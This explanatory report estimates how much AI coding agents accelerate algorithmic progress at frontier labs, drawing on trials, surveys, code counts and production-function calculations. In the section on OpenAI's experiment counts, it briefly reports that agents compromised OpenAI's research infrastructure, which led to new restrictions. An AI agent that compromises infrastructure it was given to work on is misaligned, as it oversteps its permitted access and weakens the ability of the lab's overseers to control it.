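# Whether AI-driven gains in software engineering speed up algorithmic progress at frontier AI labs

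## The question and the quantities in it

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in training methods or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute, meaning fewer arithmetic operations during training. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, improve their next model mainly by finding better methods or by spending more compute on training. Finding better methods depends largely on software, because staff write code to prepare data, run experiments and keep training runs going on thousands of chips. Since 2025 the labs have handed more and more of that coding to AI agents, programs built on language models that can write, run and correct code with little supervision. If the agents also speed up algorithmic progress, the gains could compound, because better methods produce better models, which write better code.

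Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because there are several steps between writing code and producing a better model, and some of the gain is lost at most of those steps.

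### How labs make a frontier model

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes model training in deliberately simple terms. A lab builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text piece by piece. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A task and its grader together are called an RL environment. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to do many things, including solving science problems and writing code.

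A large training run comes at the end of a longer process. Someone has an idea, such as a change to the network's design, a new filter for the training text or a different way of grading. Someone then codes it, tries it on a smaller model and uses the results to decide whether it deserves a larger trial. Experiment compute is the computing power used in these trials, as distinct from training compute, which is used for a model the lab keeps or releases.

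Anthropic divides the human work in AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). It reports that agents now write most of the code, can work out the method for a loosely described engineering problem, and match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. People still choose the goals, judge which results to trust, and decide when to give up on an approach. A trial run also still occupies chips for as long as its computation takes, however quickly an agent wrote the script for it.

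### Four speeds that are easy to confuse

The coding speed-up is how many times faster an engineer produces a given piece of code with AI than without it. It differs from the eightfold figure, which measures code output. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, output rises by the coding speed-up multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. An engineer who used to spend half the week coding merges eight times as much code if they now code five times as fast and, because coding has become so rewarding, spend four-fifths of the week on it. Their output also rises eightfold if they code twenty times as fast but spend only a fifth of the week coding.

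Researcher uplift is how many times more research work one researcher gets done with AI, counting all tasks, including thinking, meetings and reading results as well as coding. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it by a hypothetical swap in which staff lose all AI assistance but do everything, including meetings, X times faster. The uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent to the swap. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration" and distinguishes it from several quantities that people call by the same name in conversation. Multiplying the headcount by X is worth much less than multiplying everyone's speed by X. Estimating how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI probably overstates the uplift, because people with agents take on marginal jobs that they would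 otherwise have skipped. The share of work that AI does is also a different quantity, since agents that do 90% of the work can be worth far less than a tenfold uplift.

The research speed-up is how many times faster a lab's algorithms improve because of AI, after accounting for limits such as experiment compute. Its inputs include researcher uplift and compute. Kwa and Redwood Research both call this the "R&D" speed-up.

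The overall speed-up is how many times faster model capabilities improve, counting both algorithmic progress and growth in training compute. Faster research raises only the algorithmic part, because using agents to write code does not add chips for the next training run. The overall speed-up is therefore smaller than the research speed-up unless training compute also starts growing faster.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

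The two later speeds can be measured by the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures algorithmic progress this way and gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold across the three model families used for calibration.

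Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations, and its methods then become six times as efficient over a year. It could now reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the lab instead uses the new methods and triples its training compute to 3 × 10^25 operations. Matching the resulting model with the old methods would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 operations. This is the new model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. Effective compute has grown eighteenfold, because methods improved sixfold and training compute tripled.

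If research runs twice as fast, methods improve in six months as much as they used to in twelve. A year then brings two sixfold gains, which multiply to 36. With training compute still tripling each year, effective compute grows 108-fold a year instead of 18-fold. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of 108 is 1.62 times the logarithm of 18, so doubling the pace of research speeds up capability growth by a factor of about 1.6.

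The same answer comes from a weighted average. In the example, algorithms supply 62% of normal progress (the logarithm of 6 over the logarithm of 18) and training compute the other 38%. If s is the algorithmic share, then

overall speed-up = s × research speed-up + (1 − s)

which here is 0.62 × 2 + 0.38, or 1.62 again. Redwood Research uses the same formula with s at about two-thirds.

Under this definition, better data counts as algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suspects that it accounts for most of the measured gain. The size of an improvement can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each input, might reduce the compute needed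 by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A lab that scales up an old idea of this kind will then record an efficiency gain even if its engineers and their agents found nothing new that year. Terms also differ between papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" for a different quantity, the amount of AI research work that a stock of chips can supply.

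### A scale for capability

Any statement that capabilities improve "twice as fast" needs a scale on which to measure them, and single benchmarks make poor ones, since a model that scores 99% has little room left to show improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits all of them at once so that the expected score comes close to the scores observed:

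expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. On two benchmarks of difficulty 145.4, a model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% if the slope is 0.08, and from 25% to 72% if it is 0.21. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else on the scale relative to them.

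The points are arbitrary, and only comparisons between scores are meaningful, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rise to 28 points a year would mean that measured progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, which picks up gains from later training that a measure of text prediction misses. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news summary of Kaplan's article. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index, and a developer can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known tests.

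### Production functions

We still need to work out how much faster coding increases research, and how much more research work speeds up algorithmic progress. Both are examples of a familiar problem in economics, in which one of several inputs to a product becomes much more plentiful while the rest stay the same. Economists analyze such problems with a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output for given amounts of the inputs.

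The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. With research labour L and experiment compute C as inputs, research output Y is

Y = L^a × C^(1−a)

where a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If L and C both rise fourfold, so does Y. If only labour rises fourfold and the two weights are equal (a = 0.5), output rises by 4^0.5, which is 2.

Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular assumption about how well labour can stand in for compute. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, leaves that open:

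Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, buyers in a market change the ratio in which they use the two by about σ percent. Kwa's examples are butter and margarine, which replace each other easily and so have a high σ, and left and right shoes, which have a σ close to zero because extra left shoes are useless. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

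The table shows research output when labour rises fourfold or a hundredfold and compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Labour ×4 | Labour ×100 | Ceiling, however much labour rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.5 | 50.5 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.25 | 30.3 | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |
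| 0.25 (strong complements) | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

When labour and compute are complements, the fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on output. At σ = 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could no more than double it. The ceiling matters far more for large increases in labour than for small ones. Leaving out the extreme case of perfect complements, the rows differ by a factor of two when labour rises fourfold and by a factor of forty when it rises a hundredfold. Much of the dispute over σ concerns a future in which AI does all the research, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the CES function to that case. For the moderate uplifts under discussion at labs today, the weight a can matter about as much as σ. Redwood Research prefers a = 0.55 but finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Under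 Cobb-Douglas, a fourfold uplift multiplies output by 1.5 at the low end of that range and by 2.6 at the high end.

We use the tool twice, with different inputs. For one researcher's week, it describes how coding and all other tasks combine into research work. For the whole lab, it describes how research work and experiment compute combine into better algorithms. σ may differ between the two uses, so an argument that coding and thinking can replace each other fairly easily does not show that research work and compute can.

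### From code to capabilities, in order

Estimating how much the agents speed up algorithmic progress requires working through the quantities in order, because the result of each step is an input to the next. The numbers below follow Kwa's calculation for Anthropic, with Redwood Research's weights for the last conversion. They are meant to show how the steps connect, and every one of them is open to dispute.

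1. Establish how much more useful code engineers produce. The raw count is 8×, which Anthropic itself considers almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain.
2. Weigh coding against the rest of a researcher's work. If coding took half the time before agents arrived, and agents help with nothing else, Cobb-Douglas gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, about 2.8.
3. Combine that uplift with experiment compute. With a labour weight of 0.55 and no extra compute, the research speed-up is 2.83^0.55, about 1.8.
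4. Weigh algorithms against growth in training compute. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, the overall speed-up is about 1.5.
5. Compare the answer with what has happened at the labs: which improvements to training methods agents have found, and whether capability scores have risen faster. METR's doubling is well above 1.5. Agents may be helping with more than code, the lab may have run more experiments for other reasons, or one of the weights may be wrong.

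## Measuring how much faster engineers work

Published estimates of the factor by which AI speeds up engineers range from slightly below 1, a slowdown, to about 13. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Trials measure how long people take on fixed tasks, surveys measure what people believe, code counts measure volume, and usage logs measure how much people run the agents. The most rigorous evidence is also the oldest and covers the weakest tools, so its results don't directly give the speedup at a lab in late 2026.

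### Randomised trials

The best-designed measurement dates from early 2025, before most developers handed whole tasks to agents. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 bugs and features they planned to work on, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

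Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, which means they worked at about 0.84 times their speed without it. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The trial's main strength is that developers defined each task before the coin flip. Earlier field experiments found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging). Those counts can all rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code or a developer may split one change into three. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by setting everyone the same exercise, but the exercises tend to be easy for AI. In one experiment, which found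 a 56% speed-up, developers built a very basic web server.

*Not So Fast*, a commentary on the trial, addresses the obvious objections to its result. The slowdown did not fade over the weeks, as it should have if developers had been working extra hard without AI to outdo it. They left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions. Screen recordings gave similar results to the times that developers reported. Developers could leave AI switched off wherever they expected no benefit, so the slowdown suggests that they often used it where it did not help. On many tasks they said they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they used AI as normal, but it still did not save them time.

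The setting was unusually hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them very well. A lab researcher who needs a throwaway script to plot some results faces nearly the opposite conditions. The result is now out of date as an estimate of the speed-up, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not hold for later models. The gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and the measured effect still matters, because most of the newer evidence relies on people's own estimates.

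METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials, converted into speed-ups.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
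| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR does not trust the central estimates either. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Tasks had also become harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long either job had taken.

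These problems probably push the estimate down, and the bias could be large. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours without AI and that AI speeds up by a factor of 1.1, plus two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. One participant described avoiding this second kind of task for fear of having to do it without AI. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial would measure a speed-up of 1.1. All ten tasks would take 56 hours without AI and about 18.5 hours with it, a speed-up of about 3.

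*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, uses METR's data to estimate the missing part. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and gives more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that gained most. With values chosen to lean high, the estimated speed-up is 20%. But this method can only extrapolate from tasks that developers were willing to submit, so it would miss most of the gain in the example above.

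METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up substantially, but that this trial design no longer measures by how much. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or a return to set exercises. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop developers from withholding individual tasks from the trial. But those who most dislike working without AI would then be even less likely to sign up.

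### Whether the work was worth doing

The developer in the invented example might not have done the two 20-hour tasks without AI, in which case counting 40 hours of saved labour exaggerates the benefit. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose now that they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth after they change how they spend their time. If people divide their time sensibly, uplift in value lies between the other two.

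METR illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and code changes in an eight-hour day. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. AI cuts the code change to one hour but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer needs both kinds of work, so METR represents the value of a day as the square root of documents times code changes. Under that formula, the engineer does best by splitting the day evenly both before and after AI, which raises daily output from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each.

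| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed-up | 5 hours ÷ 1 hour | 5 |
| Code changes per day | 4 ÷ 0.8 | 5 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 24 hours by hand ÷ 8 hours with AI | 3 |
| Uplift in value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours by hand ÷ 4.8 hours with AI | 1.7 |

All of these numbers can be accurate for the same engineer using the same tool. Uplift in value is the most useful for estimating algorithmic progress because it comes closest to researcher uplift. The gaps between the measures widen as agents improve. If AI only doubles the speed of writing code, and a document and a code change each take an hour without AI, uplift is 1.33 on old tasks and 1.5 on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. The ordering of the three measures depends on people knowing where AI helps them,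 and the developers in the 2025 trial did not.

### Estimates from records of work

Logs of people's work with agents are a cheaper alternative to trials. METR (2026) collected 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people.

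METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on productivity gains. The model's time estimates tended to be longer than people's in the 34 cases where METR could compare them. Several staff members also estimated their own savings on particular days, and all of their estimates were lower than the model's. The logs leave out everything people did without the agent, and they include Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. In one small sample of a staff member's pull requests, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

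The logs capture people running several agents at once, which METR's trials could not. The person with the largest time savings averaged at least 2.3 agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. A trial that times one task after another would miss much of the benefit of running agents in parallel, though the extra tasks people take on this way may be less valuable.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI's engineers build partly with Codex itself. Three language models estimated how many hours each merged pull request would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI added up the estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is based on only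 101 working days. The share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, so nearly all of the rise came in 2026. The models ranked the pull requests similarly, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### What staff say

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It asked separately how much faster they completed tasks with AI and how much more value they produced. One of several value questions asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The median reported gain was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents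 put their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is weak. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards thinking that they lowered their estimates because they know about the 2025 trial, but they may also do different work or have lowered their estimates too far.

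In a March 2026 Anthropic poll, 130 employees from across its research teams compared their output using a model called Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and developers often overestimate their gains. Part of the difference from METR's survey may be real, since Anthropic's researchers use its newest models before the public does.

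Anthropic's poll asked about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys instead think about the tasks they do now. If so, the fourfold figure is closer to an uplift on new tasks, the highest of METR's three measures.

An earlier Anthropic survey had problems that probably pushed the answers the other way. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on this survey of 16 staff members to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, points out that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined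 as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially chose a probability above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of outside evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model.

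No single correction can fix the bias in staff surveys, because its direction depends on the question. People asked how much AI helps them tend to exaggerate, while people asked to confirm that a model is not yet dangerous may understate what it can do.

### Code merged per engineer

Code counts do not depend on anyone's memory or optimism. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a rise after four flat years. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to inflate the count on purpose.

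But a line of code may no longer represent the same amount of work. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. It attributes this growth to AI's wordier code. If all of the growth were padding, and Anthropic's code had become equally padded, an eightfold rise in lines would represent about a fivefold rise in work. Developers in the 2025 trial also added 47% more lines per unit of expected work when they could use AI, although they took longer. That comparison is noisy because a single auto-generated file can dominate the line count.

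Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the count overstated the gain more at the start of the surge than at the end.

Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes benefit customers, but it is hard to see how they make the next model cheaper to train. A company-wide count of merged code does not distinguish this kind of work from code for experiments.

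Merged code is at least a better measure than generated code, because it has already passed review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) finds that gains shrink between writing code and releasing software, and estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI-generated code and human review at 0.25. At that value, generating more code helps little unless people can also review more of it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now also checks each proposed change. If engineers have responded to the bottleneck by approving changes with less scrutiny, the amount of merged code will have risen partly for that reason.

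The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how fast engineers work, and it depends heavily on which code is counted. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026 to Claude, while its leaders have said 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's earlier *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at around 50% of merged code, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts.

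### Agent use and experiment counts at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

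Fortune (2026) called such details of how AI accelerates OpenAI's research "striking", and OpenAI has since repeated the 3.1 figure in an argument about what businesses can do with agents. The figure is based on how long agents run, so an agent that spends six hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours on a useful result. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall by half. Over the preceding six months, people had also stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

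Spending on AI is a similarly flawed measure. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily spending jumping from about $150 in June to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A new model can raise spending because it costs more per word, people are curious about it, or it is useful, and the chart doesn't show which. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median research user's output from AI tools, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models produce), grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but nobody suggests that research output grew nearly as much.

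The experiment count is closer to what matters, but OpenAI notes that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. If a lab doubles its chips and keeps the same staff, each researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from AI. The count also rises if researchers break one large trial into ten small ones. Separating the effect of agents from that of chips would require knowing how much compute each experiment used and how many experiments led to a change in training.

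The record month was also unusual. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI imposed new restrictions and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Further limits on Astra models followed on 7 August. In the workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week, while other models' share grew enough to offset most of the drop. If the replacement experiments were smaller or used less compute, the number of experiments per researcher could have risen without anyone working faster.

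OpenAI's less prominent data on requests for technical support may be more informative. Researchers now post fewer questions in an internal support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments would not run. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where these questions have gone instead. This is direct evidence that agents have reduced one delay in research, though it does not show how much time researchers used to lose to it.

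### Choosing a measure and discounting self-reports

No single measure that labs publish settles how much faster engineers work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research and recommends using them in combination. They include trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams on research tasks, regular staff surveys, computing costs as a share of research spending, and software that automatically tracks how researchers divide their time. Labs could start collecting some of these quickly, but several have the same weakness as OpenAI's experiment count. For example, computing's share of spending rises when AI replaces staff, but also when a lab buys more chips. Time tracking would be especially useful for this question because it would show how much of the week researchers spend coding.

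Until labs publish such data, a few rules help in reading the figures that exist:

- Check which quantity a number measures. Time on fixed tasks gives something close to a coding speed-up. Questions about value come closer to researcher uplift. Lines of code, tokens and agent hours give neither without further assumptions.
- Treat estimates from work logs as ceilings. Treat a trial as a floor if people avoided it, or held tasks back, because they expected AI to help a lot.
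- Look for anything else that grew over the same period, above all compute, staff numbers and the price of the models.
- In surveys, prefer precise questions about value to general ones about speed, and read the answer options before the results. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a team's gains more soberly than its members do.
- Give more weight to changes over time when the same people answer the same question, since a constant tendency to exaggerate partly cancels out.

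Two comparisons give a rough idea of how much to discount self-reports. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overstated the effect by a factor of 1.5. In METR's 2026 survey, the median reported gain in speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median reported gains in value. Dividing the median answer in Anthropic's poll, a fourfold gain, by 1.5 to 2.1 gives about 1.9 to 2.7. Using merged code instead of self-reports, Kwa also estimates that researcher uplift at Anthropic is above 2, although others at METR disagree.

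The discount could be too small, because the first comparison corrects for misjudging time and the second for doing less valuable work. Applying both corrections would reduce the fourfold figure to between 1.3 and 1.8. The discount could also be too large. The 2025 developers were misjudging a small effect, and people may be better at noticing a large one. Anthropic also tried to word its question to exclude work that people would not otherwise have done, so the second comparison may partly correct for the same problem twice. A gain of 2 to 2.7 times is a reasonable working range for Anthropic's researchers in March 2026, but the evidence does not rule out a figure below 2.

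## From faster coding to more research per researcher

Agents that write code faster don't save researchers time on choosing experiments, interpreting results or sitting in meetings. The researcher uplift from faster coding depends on how much of the week researchers spent coding before they used agents, and on what they do with the time they save.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers faced the same problem in the 1960s. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued against relying on machines with many processors, because some parts of a program have to run one after another and extra processors don't speed those parts up. His argument became a formula known as Amdahl's law.

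Suppose a fixed batch of work takes a researcher one week without AI, and coding takes up a fraction p of that week. If coding becomes g times as fast, it takes only p/g of a week. Everything else still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

If coding takes half of a researcher's week, doubling coding speed makes the researcher 1.33 times as fast overall. An eightfold coding speed-up raises this to 1.78, and instant coding raises it to 2.

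Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs as much code and as much thought as before. It therefore gives what METR calls uplift on old tasks, which is also the result of the CES function at σ = 0, where coding and other work are perfect complements. A researcher could then finish at most twice as many projects, and so would write at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. The law can describe them only if at least three-quarters of their current code is padding or waste. Otherwise, they have changed how they spend their time, and the calculation has to account for that.

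### Working backwards from the amount of code

In a July 2026 note, Kwa starts from Anthropic's published code output instead of the coding speed-up, which nobody outside the company knows. In the simplest version, research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and all other work, and the weight of code, β, is the share of time that coding took before AI. Under this function, the best split of the week stays the same however fast coding becomes, so if agents help only with coding, the amount of other work doesn't change. Research output then rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the factor by which code output grew. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

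The β of 0.5 is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he is very unsure of it. The estimated uplift is sensitive to this value, ranging from 1.9 if coding takes 30% of the week to 4.3 if it takes 70%. It falls below 2 when coding takes less than a third of the week. Labs could replace the guess with data fairly easily, since METR already asked technical workers in its 2026 survey how they divide their time.

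The answer is much less sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else. With a general CES function, and researchers who divide their time as well as they can, Kwa derives two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is researcher uplift and g is the coding speed-up. M is known, so each choice of σ leaves two equations with two unknowns. At σ = 2, for example, the first equation becomes U = 0.5g + 0.5 and the second becomes 8 = g²/U. Combining them gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is 4.83 and U is 2.91. Producing eight times the code at 4.83 times the speed takes 1.66 times the hours, so coding has grown from 50% to 83% of the week. The same procedure gives the other rows.

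| σ | Implied coding speed-up | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift changes little between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 because two effects offset each other. If coding and other work are complements, extra code adds little by itself, so researchers shift their time to whatever limits their progress. They could then produce eight times the code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free many hours for other work. If the two are substitutes, extra code adds more, but researchers also spend more time coding. Part of the eightfold rise in code then comes from those extra hours, so the speed-up in coding is smaller.

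The offset is nearly exact only because of the particular number 8. For values of σ near 1, Kwa's approximation is

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The bracket equals zero when ln M is 2, so when M is e², about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08. Away from that point σ matters again. When Anthropic's code output stood at 2.5 times its baseline, in late 2025, the equations gave an uplift of anywhere from 1.45 at σ = 2 to 1.72 at σ = 0.5. If output reaches 30 times the baseline, they will give 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2, and the method will say little without a good estimate of σ.

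Even so, code output is a better starting point than the coding speed-up. If a lab knew only that its staff coded eight times as fast, its estimate of uplift would range from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 4.5 at σ = 2. Code output narrows this range because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time, which depends partly on how much the extra code is worth to them.

The table can also be used to infer σ. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that coding has sped up by less than 23 times and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. If so, σ is at least 0.5, which rules out strong complementarity between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. Records of how staff spend their time would narrow the estimate, and an unchanged coding share would put σ near 1. Such records would need a careful definition of coding, though, because much of it now consists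 of giving an agent instructions and checking back later.

### Routine code and code that matters

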